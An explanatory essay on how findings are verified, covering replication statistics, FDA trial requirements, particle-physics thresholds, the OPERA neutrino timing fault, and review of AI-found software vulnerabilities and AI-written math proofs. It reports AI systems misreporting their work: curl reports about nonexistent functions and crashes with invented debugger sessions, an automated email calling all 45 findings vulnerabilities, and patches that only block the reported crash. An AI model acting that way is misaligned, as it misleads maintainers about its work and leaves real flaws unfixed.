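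Careful reading still provides some evidence of whether a claim will replicate. SCORE, a research programme funded by the US Defense Department's research agency DARPA, asked people to predict which published claims would replicate. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that two groups of forecasters were right 76% and 78% of the time on their best measures. About half of the claims replicated, so guessing would have been right about half the time. None of the three automated methods SCORE tested was consistently effective.

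### What each kind of repetition can catch

SCORE distinguishes reproducibility, robustness and replicability, the first three rows of the table. The fourth row is a test of the same claim by another method.

| Check | What changes | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Only the person doing the analysis | Coding slips and misreported numbers | Bad data or an unlucky sample |
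| Robustness test | The analysis | A result that depends on one choice of analysis | Bad data or an unlucky sample |
| Replication | The data | An unlucky sample | A flaw that the repeat copies from the original |
| Test by another method | The data and the method | A flaw in the original method | A mistake common to both methods |

SCORE found that data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. Of the 143 papers that researchers tested, 54% reproduced precisely and 74% at least approximately. Those rates were 77% and 91% when the original authors had shared both data and code, but only 11% and 38% when researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

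Some replications fail because the checker makes a mistake. In *The reliability of replications*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025) had 85 teams reproduce one published analysis of immigration and policy preferences. Teams that received the original code matched the sign and statistical significance of the results 95.7% of the time, compared with 89.3% for teams that received only a description. For matches to two decimal places, the rates were 76.9% and 48.1%. But a team that reuses the original code also reproduces any bugs in it. Writing new code is more independent but more prone to new mistakes, so when the two results differ, someone has to find out why.

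### How often published results replicate

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, reported on its attempt to repeat 100 psychology studies. Only 36% of the replications had statistically significant results, compared with 97% of the original studies.

SCORE covered more fields. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Under the most common standard, which requires a significant result with the same pattern as the original, 49% of the papers replicated. Another 40% showed no significant effect, and about 10% showed a significant effect with an opposing pattern. The median correlation, a measure of how strongly two things are related, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

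The replication rate depends heavily on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures and got rates from 29% to 75%. The highest rate came from pooling the original and new data, which counts the original study as evidence for itself. The lowest came from checking whether the original estimate fell within the replication's margin of error. A real effect can fail that test if the first study overestimated its size.

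One failed replication may not be conclusive. *Evaluation of replication success* (van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás, 2026) examined methods for judging success at SCORE's typical sample sizes and concluded that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a definite answer.

Tyner and colleagues' figures for psychology help explain why. The median original study had 107 participants and the median replication had 540. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study of 107 people has about a 17% chance of reaching significance, and to do so it must find a correlation of at least 0.19, nearly twice the true value. If journals publish mainly significant results, readers will see the exaggerated estimates. A replication with 540 people would have only a 64% chance of detecting the real effect, but someone who trusted the original estimate would think it almost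 certain to succeed. The team's replications had a median 99.6% chance of detecting effects of the original size.

### Plausibility and sample size

A statistically significant result raises the odds that an effect is real in the same way a reviewer's confirmation does. A study's power is the share of real effects it detects, and it rises with sample size. At the usual 5% threshold, the study also gives a significant result for 5% of effects that don't exist, so a significant result multiplies the odds by the power divided by 0.05.

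The next table combines two levels of prior plausibility with two levels of statistical power. The last column assumes a large replication that detects 95% of real effects and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones.

| Tested ideas that are true | Power of the original study | Significant results that are true | Significant results that replicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 94% | 90% |
| 50% | 20% | 80% | 77% |
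| 10% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| 10% | 20% | 31% | 33% |

In a field that tests surprising ideas on small samples, most significant results will probably be false, even if the researchers make no mistakes. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) illustrates this with early-stage Alzheimer's research. If 5% of proposed drug targets are right and studies have 50% power, only 34% of significant results are true. Larger samples alone could raise that share to at most 51%. A second significant result from an independent study of the same size would raise the share to 84%, but half of the true targets would fail the second study.

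SCORE's data fit the prediction about sample size only loosely. In van Aert and colleagues' reanalysis of 225 claims, 93% of the education replications were significant, and the median original sample was 9,189 people. In psychology, 53% were significant and the median sample was 107. But sociology had a larger median sample than psychology, at 813, and a lower rate, at 41%. The reanalysis covered only 15 education claims and 22 sociology claims, and Tyner and colleagues found no significant difference in replication rates between fields.

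### Many analysts, one dataset

Researchers working from the same dataset can analyze it in different ways. For example, they may drop extreme values or keep them, and adjust for income, age, both or neither. Several combinations of these choices may be reasonable, but a paper usually reports the result of only one.

For each of 100 papers, SCORE asked at least five analysts to answer the paper's question from its data in whatever way they thought best. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original estimate on a standard scale of effect size, and 57% came within 0.20. The analysts reached the original conclusion more often, in 74% of the reanalyses. In 24% they found no effect or an inconclusive result, and in 2% they found the opposite effect.

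This kind of check is useful when a decision depends on one complicated analysis. *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* recommends that journals and funders consider asking for independent analyses whenever it is crucial to know whether a conclusion holds under other methods. But all five analysts use the same sample, so if it exaggerates an effect, they will all tend to overestimate it. Their agreement shows that the conclusion doesn't depend on one person's choices, but it is weaker evidence than agreement across five new samples.

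A paper that passes one kind of check may fail another. SCORE's researchers found that their measures of repeatability and credibility were only weakly related, so a successful reproduction is a poor substitute for a replication.

### Two trials for a new drug

Congress began requiring "substantial evidence" for drug approval in 1962, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) long interpreted this as success in two adequate and well-controlled trials, according to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*.

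Drug trials commonly use a one-sided significance level of 0.025, so a useless drug has a one-in-40 chance of passing. Its chance of passing two independent trials is one in 1,600 (0.025 × 0.025).

A single trial can provide the same protection against chance as two trials if its threshold is one in 1,600. If each of two trials has 90% power, both will succeed for 81% of effective drugs. One trial with the stricter threshold could match that success rate with about 20% fewer patients in total. The better reason to run a second trial is that the first may have had a flaw that no significance level can reveal.

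The second trial helps less if it copies the first. Suppose that for one useless drug in 100, patients can tell from a side effect that they are taking the drug, and their expectations improve their scores enough for any trial of that design to succeed. About one useless drug in 94 would then pass two identical trials, instead of one in 1,600. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance document, advises that two trials with different designs may be more persuasive than two identical ones, because an unrecognised flaw is less likely to affect both.

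The same draft puts more weight on single trials. Since 1997, US law has let the FDA rely on one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as data on a related disease. Kaplan (2026) found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that, from 2017, new drugs were most often approved on the basis of one study. In February 2026, Prasad and Makary announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad headed its centre for biological products.

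The FDA's 2019 draft discussed two trials first, while the June 2026 revision begins with one trial and describes two ways to make it sufficient. A company can combine an ordinary trial with strong confirmatory evidence, usually from trials of related diseases or similar drugs, or it can support a "highly persuasive" trial with early-phase evidence. The agency can still recommend a second trial, for instance when the first doesn't represent the patients who will use the drug. The law has not changed, and the revision is a non-binding draft whose comment period closed in September, according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*.

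Prasad and Makary argue that two trials made sense when developers knew little about how drugs worked. Laboratory evidence can now make a drug plausible before the trial starts, and another trial can cost $30 million to $150 million. Their argument depends on how plausible the drug is. *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) notes that about 30% of trials by SWOG, a US cancer research network, had positive results. If 30% is a fair estimate of a drug's chance of working before any trial, and trials have 90% power, one success raises that chance to 94% and two raise it to 99.8%. If the chance starts at only 5%, one success raises it to 65% and two to 98.6%. The FDA's draft warns that the usual significance level may be too lenient for a single trial when the prior probability is low.

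They also point out that even four trials can mislead if they all compare the drug with an outdated treatment. This is a good reason to design trials better, but it doesn't show that a second trial with a different design would be useless.

Critics of the FDA's one-trial policy worry most about drugs for common diseases. AJMC, a managed-care publication, expects the policy to affect these drugs most, because the FDA already often approved cancer and rare-disease drugs on one trial. An expert in BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* argues that for conditions such as diabetes, even one large trial may not show all the benefits and risks. A second trial also provides a backup. Clinical Supply Leader calculates that if supply or conduct problems ruin 4% of trials, a company has a 4% chance of ending up with no usable data from one trial, compared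 with 0.16% from two independent trials.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has accepted single-study applications since 2001, but asks for "exceptionally compelling" results and statistical evidence considerably stronger than the usual 5% threshold. The stronger evidence addresses the protection against chance that is lost without a second trial. In its draft, the FDA also asks for persuasive results, but the significance level depends on the drug. The EMA's leaders argued in September 2026 against making one trial a rigid default.

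### Five sigma

Particle physicists look for new particles by searching for bumps in charts of their data. By convention, they claim a discovery only if the chance of ordinary background processes producing a bump at least that large is at most about three in ten million. This threshold is called five sigma because it is five standard deviations above the level expected from background alone. Lyons (2013) reports in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* that journals are very reluctant to print the word "discovery" for anything weaker.

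One reason for such caution is the look-elsewhere effect: people who look in enough places will find something striking by chance. In the 1960s the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that his field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year, as *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) recounts. If none of them were real, about 135 a year would exceed three sigma, three a year would exceed four sigma, and only one every 35 years would exceed five sigma.

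The threshold also allows for mistakes in estimating uncertainty. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) points out that if physicists underestimate the uncertainty by half, an apparent four-sigma effect is really a two-sigma one.

Some physicists object to using one threshold for every claim. Most physicists would have bet that the Higgs boson existed before anyone detected it, according to *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013), so it arguably needed less evidence than a particle nobody expected. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) traces the five-sigma convention to particle searches in the 1960s, when the advice was that a bump in the data below about five sigma "calls only for a repeat of the experiment".

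Where possible, physicists also want a second experiment to confirm a result. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva has two large detectors, ATLAS and CMS, whose separate teams look for many of the same particles. A signal that both teams see can still be false if neither result reaches the threshold. ATLAS saw signs of a new particle at an energy of 750 GeV with a significance of 3.9 sigma, and CMS saw them with a significance of 3.4 sigma. The signal disappeared when the teams collected more data, according to *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019).

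### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

A strict threshold doesn't protect against a faulty instrument. In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, had travelled faster than light. The neutrinos travelled about 730 kilometres from the CERN laboratory near Geneva to OPERA's detector at Gran Sasso in Italy, and apparently arrived 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have.

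Critics suspected that the long proton pulses used to make the neutrinos had biased the timing, so OPERA repeated the measurement in a way that avoided the problem. *New Chance for Researches on Lorentz Violation* (2012) reports that twenty neutrinos again arrived about 60 nanoseconds early, with an uncertainty of 10 nanoseconds. This was a six-sigma result, but it relied on the same detector and timing system as the first measurement.

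The main fault was in a fibre-optic cable that brought the GPS time signal to OPERA's master clock. A poor connection delayed the signal by about 73 nanoseconds, according to *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS* (2011). The clock was therefore behind, so the detector recorded each arrival too early. An oscillator in the clock also ran about one part in eight million too fast, which partly offset the delay.

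Averaging more measurements reduces their random error but not an error they all share, so measuring more neutrinos would have made the OPERA physicists more certain of the wrong answer.

Another detector in the same underground laboratory, LVD, helped explain the result. Cosmic-ray particles called muons sometimes travelled almost horizontally through OPERA and then through LVD. According to *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (2013), this happened only about twice a week, but over several years it let physicists compare the two detectors' clocks. *Uncertainties in Constraints from Pair Production on Superluminal Neutrinos* (2012) reports that the clocks were about 73 nanoseconds out of step from the middle of 2008 until the end of 2011. The fault was therefore present during both the original measurement and the repeat.

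The third detector, ICARUS, timed seven neutrinos from the same beam in October and November 2011 and found speeds consistent with the speed of light. The sample was small, but its timing did not depend on OPERA's faulty connection. Both experiments used CERN's beam, so an error made at CERN could have affected both. Their disagreement therefore suggested a problem at OPERA's end.

OPERA measured the neutrinos' speed again in May 2012 with an improved timing system. Their travel time differed from light's by 0.6 nanoseconds, well within the systematic uncertainty of 3.0 nanoseconds, according to *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS* (2012).

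### Testing an AI finding afresh

An organisation that can run a new test of an AI finding should usually do so before asking someone else to review the report. A drug company may need years and millions of dollars for a new trial, but a pharmacy's engineers may need only an hour to try a reported attack on a copy of its website. For a mathematical proof, there is no new data to collect, but a proof checker can verify the steps.

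The new test should share as little equipment as possible with the old one. If three engineers run the model's attack on the same test copy, and that copy lacks a protection that the live site has, all three attacks will succeed, just as OPERA's second batch of neutrinos also appeared to arrive early. A better check would be for one engineer to write a new attack and try it on a fresh copy built from the live site's configuration.

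Fresh data matter even more when a model has searched for patterns. Suppose the pharmacy chain asks a model to search its records for drugs that cause side effects. The model tests 10,000 possible links with 80% power and a 5% significance threshold, and 100 of the links are real. It will report about 80 real links and 495 false ones, so only 14% of its findings are true. Pharmacists reading the reports may find a plausible explanation for many of the false links.

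If the team tests those 575 links on the next year's records, with the same power and threshold, about 64 real links and 25 false ones will pass, so 72% of the links that pass will be real. Testing those links again on another year's records will raise the figure to about 98%. To calculate this, the team needs to know how many links the model tested, including those it didn't report.

The new sample should also be large enough to detect an effect smaller than the model's estimate. Detecting a correlation of 0.10 takes about six times as many people as detecting one of 0.25. A failed retest cuts the odds that a link is real by a factor of almost five if the retest had 80% power, but barely changes them if it had 20% power.

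Next year's records from the same pharmacy chain can't expose an error in how the chain keeps them. If its software files some prescriptions under the wrong drug, the same false link will appear every year. Records from another chain that uses different software would be a better test, even if there were fewer of them.

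## How AI-found software vulnerabilities are checked

A software flaw is easier to retest than most AI findings because a reviewer can often run the attack and watch what the program does. But reviewers can't keep up with the number of flaws AI models report. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes running totals that show how far behind reviewers are.

### From candidate to patch

Anthropic uses its models, including one called Claude Mythos Preview, to search open-source software for vulnerabilities. On the full route, a finding goes through five steps:

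1. A model proposes a candidate vulnerability, which joins a list for human review.
2. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the flaw, decides whether it is real and rates its severity.
3. If the flaw is real, the firm writes a report for the software's maintainers, the people who look after its code.
4. The maintainers decide whether the flaw matters and whether to fix it.
5. They release a patch, sometimes with a public advisory.

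These were the counts on 2 November 2026, for findings from the previous year:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates proposed by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by the firm | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
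| Patched | 629 |

A finding therefore usually gets one outside check before the maintainers do their own. GitHub Security Lab, a research team at the code-hosting company GitHub, also has a researcher check every report from its AI audits (Zorz, 2026, *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*). But 63% of the reports that Anthropic sent had no outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Anthropic warns that these reports may include false positives.

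A confirmed finding may still have to wait to be reported. The firms had confirmed 4,147 more findings than Anthropic had reported through this route. Some of those probably duplicate known bugs, but Anthropic says many real ones remain unreported because it and the firms lack the capacity.

### What the 94.2% measures

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the reviewed findings. This isn't an estimate for all 37,966 candidates, because Anthropic prioritizes those of high or critical severity for review. If only 80% of the 31,590 unreviewed candidates were real, the share of real vulnerabilities across the whole list would be 82%.

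It is hard to guess whether the unreviewed findings are more or less likely to be real than the reviewed ones. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), covers 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from the outside firms, confirmed 90.6% of these as real, so findings that look severe may be no more likely to be real than the rest. Reviewing a random sample of the remaining candidates would give a better answer.

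The 94.2% figure also depends on treating the firms' verdicts as correct. Anthropic acknowledges that a firm may confirm a false finding or reject a true one, but it gives no error rate. Suppose the firms confirm 99% of true findings. If they also confirm 20% of false ones, about 77 of the 6,009 confirmed findings are false, but if they confirm 60% of false ones, about 470 are. Both cases produce a 94.2% confirmation rate. Anthropic could tell them apart by adding findings it knows to be false to the firms' queues.

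A finding can also count as confirmed if no maintainer would fix it. Anthropic counts bugs that someone had already reported and bugs outside a project's threat model (the attacks the project tries to prevent) as confirmed.

Reviewers agreed with the model less often about severity. They rated 62.4% of the 1,752 findings high or critical, so about three in ten of the real flaws were less serious than the model claimed. An organisation that shuts down a system whenever a model reports a critical flaw should therefore give more weight to the 62.4% figure than to the 94.2% figure.

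### curl's experience

Maintainers may apply a stricter test than the firms do. One of the most detailed public records comes from curl, a data-transfer program. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The pressure* (2026) that it has perhaps thirty billion installations.

In 2025 and early 2026, curl received many AI-written reports about functions that did not exist and crashes that never happened. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports on 1 February 2026 and that the reports improved from March. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he reported that invented findings had practically disappeared by October. Other projects may be faring worse. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, described a Linux Foundation survey in which low-quality AI submissions hit large projects hardest.

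Accurate reports take longer to handle than false ones. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist, but has to work out whether a real bug endangers anyone. Stenberg's slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), put the work at hours to days per report.

The number of reports has also grown. In September 2025, curl received three or four a week (Stenberg 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). By May 2026 it received more than one a day (quoted in Willison 2026, *26th May 2026*), and for several days in October it received about ten a day (Stenberg 2026, *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*). If each report takes four hours of work, ten a day would occupy five people full time. In 2025 curl's security team had seven members, and several of them usually worked on each report.

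In late October curl joined OSS-Scanner, a free Anthropic service that sends maintainers findings with proposed fixes, as Gooding (2026) describes in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*. On 5 November an automated email delivered 45 claimed vulnerabilities, apparently without an outside check. Anthropic's analysis had rated one medium and 44 low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

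| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) described a real problem, which is close to the firms' confirmation rate. But only 11% were vulnerabilities, although the email had described them all that way. If curl had applied the fix suggested in the completely wrong finding, it would have introduced the vulnerability that the report warned about.

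The 11% figure is not a reliable guide for other projects. Anthropic's own analysis had rated nearly all of the findings low, and curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world. The project had also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. In the spring it had confirmed about 15–16% of reports, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of Stenberg's post. Part of the drop to 11% may come from the stricter standard rather than from worse reports.

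Individual verdicts can change too. In April, Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability and then decided it was just a bug, as he recounts in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*.

### What a reproduced crash shows

AI tools now often supply a reproducer, which is an input or short program that triggers the bug. The reviewer runs it on a clean copy of the software, often with a sanitizer, a tool that detects when a program misuses memory. If the program fails as the report predicts, it almost certainly has a bug. This is stronger evidence than agreement among three engineers who have only read the report, because the same persuasive argument could mislead all of them. The reviewer has to run the reproducer rather than rely on the output quoted in the report, because some of the early false reports to curl included invented debugger sessions.

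A crash is much weaker evidence of severity, which depends on whether an attacker can trigger the bug and what the attacker would gain. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) complains that many AI reports rely on strange sequences of operations or combinations of options that real applications are unlikely to use. A reproducer can trigger such a bug every time even though the bug threatens almost nobody. The trial upload to a copy of the pharmacy's site is a better test of severity because it uses the same photo form an attacker would have to use.

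Rerunning the reproducer is also a poor test of a fix. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI agents on 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. The three best agents stopped the original crash in more than 97% of tasks. When the researchers tried other inputs that exploited the same flaw, the success rate fell to 75–82%. When they also required the program to keep working normally, it fell to about half.

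An example from mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language, shows how a bad patch can pass. The mruby compiler translates a program into instructions, which a second component runs. If a command has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into a list. A mistake in the compiler sometimes left exactly 15 arguments unpacked, so the second component treated an ordinary value as the location of a list and read the wrong part of memory.

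The developers corrected the compiler, while the AI agent made the program check, at the point of the crash, whether the value was a list. The agent's change stopped the reported crash, but similar commands could still cause the memory error. If the first argument was a list, the program continued with the wrong data without warning.

*AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Northwestern University study of 112 bugs. The newest Claude model in the study wrote patches that stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests for the real fix only about 61% of the time. The researchers call a patch that merely blocks the crash "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it makes people think the problem is solved.

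Estimates of how well AI fixes flaws vary with the test. Wheeler, in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, cites a 1Password study in which AI fully repaired only 26% of complex vulnerabilities. A later review found that some of the study's prompts told agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing. It calculated that 86% of the patches blocked the supplied exploit, but acknowledged that blocking an exploit is not a full repair. Newer models will probably write better patches, but a reviewer will still need to try other attacks and check that the software works normally.

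### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, tried doing more of this work before contacting maintainers. In a pilot called Codename MDASH, they reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026).

A Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then verified the remaining findings by hand and worked out a fix for each, according to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. They averaged about two days per project. If that means two days of one person's time, the checking took about an hour per report sent. An ImageMagick maintainer said an ordinary security report takes 30 minutes to an hour just to read and understand.

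By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, while Anthropic's dashboard showed patches for only 12% of its reports. The difference is smaller than it looks because Anthropic counts a flaw as patched only after the maintainers release the fix, and only 14 of the pilot's 55 fixes had been released. The six projects had also received money from a GitHub security fund, which may have helped them respond.

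The pilot's results don't show how many real flaws the filter removed. If the raw findings contained 300 different real flaws, for example, the 99 reports would cover only a third of them even if every report were correct. The team could estimate how many it missed by having someone review a random sample of the discarded findings.

Expert involvement doesn't guarantee that a maintainer will accept the findings. The security company Aisle found 35 published curl vulnerabilities in about a year. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) credits this to accurate findings backed by skilled people. But an engineer from another security firm, Trail of Bits, spent a week examining curl, apparently with OpenAI's models, and came up with 22 issues. A week later, the curl project was treating only one of them as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

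### Waiting for a check or reporting at once

Checking findings now costs far more than producing them. Stenberg's slides quote an example from the company Contrast Security, in which a scan of 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour of an engineer's time each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how fast it can disclose vulnerabilities. Roughly 28,000 of its candidate vulnerabilities have been neither reviewed by outside firms nor reported directly. At their current rate of about 6,400 reviews a year, the firms would need more than four years to clear that backlog, even if the models found nothing new. If two firms had reviewed each finding, the same effort would have covered only about 3,200 findings.

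One outside check seems reasonable before privately reporting a finding to a maintainer, because a false report wastes some of the maintainer's time but doesn't take anyone's website offline. The maintainer will also examine the finding, and usually knows more than a second firm would about how people use the software. A company deciding whether to shut down its own systems has more to lose from a false finding, so it can't assume that one check is enough.

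Sometimes even one check isn't worth the wait. Suppose Anthropic has 100 findings for a project, 94 of them real, and a firm needs four weeks to review them. The review would spare the maintainers six false reports, or about four and a half hours of work at 45 minutes each. If attackers have a 1% chance per week of discovering each real flaw, they would find about four of the 94 during those four weeks. Maintainers who can fix flaws quickly would be better off getting the reports immediately.

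Maintainers who can fix only ten flaws a month would gain much less, because most of the flaws would wait in their queue instead of Anthropic's. They would benefit more from a firm that identified the ten worst. They may also face deadlines, since researchers conventionally publish a vulnerability 90 days after reporting it.

This may explain why some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches, while others have asked for unreviewed findings. A maintainer of Netty, one of the six projects in the GitHub pilot, says that the hard part is now fixing flaws, which depends entirely on maintainers' limited time. Trail of Bits has a similar backlog in its own programme. Its *Issues found* lists 2,036 potential bugs reported across 70 projects, and maintainers had merged fixes for 466 of them.

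Waiting has also become riskier. Attackers took an average of seven days to exploit a vulnerability in 2025, down from 63 days in 2018, according to figures from the security firm Mandiant cited in *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* (Zorz, 2026). The article describes a survey of 214 security professionals, close to half of whom admitted closing or postponing findings without fully checking them, because they lacked time. Among teams that did this, 57% said at least three-quarters of the findings they did check were real, so those teams are probably rejecting many real findings without any check.

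Stenberg says that curl joined Anthropic's service willingly because reports of flaws and bugs help the project improve, but he may reconsider taking part if the findings remain so trivial. Since 26 October, curl has handled reports of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess a report or improve a fix. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws, so curl still handles reports of high and critical severity in private. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Scrutinize our assessments* that anyone with a convincing argument can also get the project to reconsider a decision that a bug is not a vulnerability.

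## How AI results in mathematics and cryptography are checked

An engineer can test a reported software flaw by running the attack, but mathematicians have to check the argument for a theorem, traditionally by having experts read it. During 2026, AI companies increasingly used a proof checker to verify the steps, which changed what people had to check.

### What a proof checker verifies

To use the proof checker Lean, a person or a model writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, adding any definitions that Lean's library lacks. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from axioms, definitions or previously checked results. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof. An author can leave a gap by typing "sorry" in place of an argument, but Lean reports the gap.

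Persuasive writing can't sway the kernel the way it can sway three engineers who read the same report. But the kernel can't check whether the formal theorem means what its author claims.

Suppose a pharmacy wants proof that its stock counts never fall below zero. An AI model writes this as a theorem that s − q is at least 0 for any natural numbers s (the stock) and q (the quantity ordered). Lean, a proof checker, accepts a one-line proof. However, in Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The theorem is true and the proof is correct, but the pharmacy's software uses ordinary integers, so an order for five boxes when only three are in stock produces a count of −2. Someone who tried 3 − 5 in Lean would see the problem, even if ten people had already read the proof and found no mistake.

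Theorems in research mathematics can also be misstated in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero. If someone forgets to exclude zero, the statement becomes false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and Lean would accept a disproof. Mathematicians would be suspicious at once, since Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s. A wrong statement of an open problem is harder to notice because the answer isn't known.

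Trying special cases is a good way to find mismatches between a formal statement and the published theorem. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) used an AI model to audit whether the two were equivalent, and the prompt suggested checking special cases of the definitions. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) is a benchmark for this kind of review. An AI auditor may still misread a theorem in the same way as the model that formalised it.

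*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) lists other things for people to examine: the informal account of the proof, the hypotheses of any imported theorems, and the claims about what is new.

### From First Proof to the unit-distance result

First Proof is a set of ten research-level problems that leading mathematicians wrote to test AI. OpenAI posted an unreleased model's attempts on 14 February 2026. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes a hurried process in which staff had the model and ChatGPT work together to verify and present the solutions, and sometimes chose the best of several attempts.

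OpenAI at first thought its answer to problem 2 was likely correct. Within a week, by 20 February, it had concluded from the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis that the answer was wrong. Picking the best-looking attempt may have contributed to the error, because it can favour a persuasive mistake over a clumsy but correct proof. On experts' advice, OpenAI still gave at least five other attempts a high chance of being correct.

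In May, OpenAI announced that a model had found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős expected the number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane to grow only slightly faster than n.

OpenAI had a reason to involve outsiders. In October 2025 it claimed that a model had solved ten of Erdős's open problems, but Thomas Bloom, who maintains the standard list of them, pointed out that the model had found published solutions. This time OpenAI took its result to nine mathematicians, according to Mentat's *The redemption proof*. Bloom co-wrote the companion paper that verified the result, as Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Math Proof Verification* also reports.

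A proof checker would not have prevented the embarrassment of 2025, because it tests whether a solution is correct, not whether it has already been published. The May result raised a milder version of the same problem. Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes a mathematician as saying that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related earlier ideas. The GitHub user plby later posted a formal Lean proof of the counterexample in *Erdos90*. This is strong evidence that the argument is right, but it doesn't show who had the ideas first.

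### Lean proofs for ten results

By August, OpenAI had released ten results in 249 pages, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. A reader who trusts Lean needs to check only that the formal statements match the claims, instead of checking 249 pages of argument.

According to *A Human Audit*, an internal model produced the arguments, people wrote the manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalised the results in Lean. If the model had misunderstood a definition, it could have made the same mistake in the manuscript and in Lean, and comparing the two would not have revealed it. A mathematician who writes the formal statement from the original problem, without looking at the model's version, is less likely to repeat the mistake. Lean can then check a proof that the two formal statements are equivalent.

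In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI takes responsibility for the proofs' correctness. Experts in Scientific American complained mainly about credit. The mathematician Fournier-Facio argued that two earlier papers had already made progress on one of the problems. OpenAI seemed to overlook that progress in its press release, although its mathematicians had tried to attribute the ideas correctly in the paper.

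### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, which leaves about 216 without one. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a note in which OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

If two experts each spent a month on every one of those 216 results, reading them in the traditional way would take 36 years of one person's time. The total may be higher. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee writes that some long, technical papers take years to review. A senior colleague of Lee's found one of the October papers so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

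Lee also asked a ChatGPT model, which called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". A chatbot's opinion is a much weaker machine check than verification in Lean, because a chatbot can reject a correct proof it fails to follow or accept a wrong one that sounds right.

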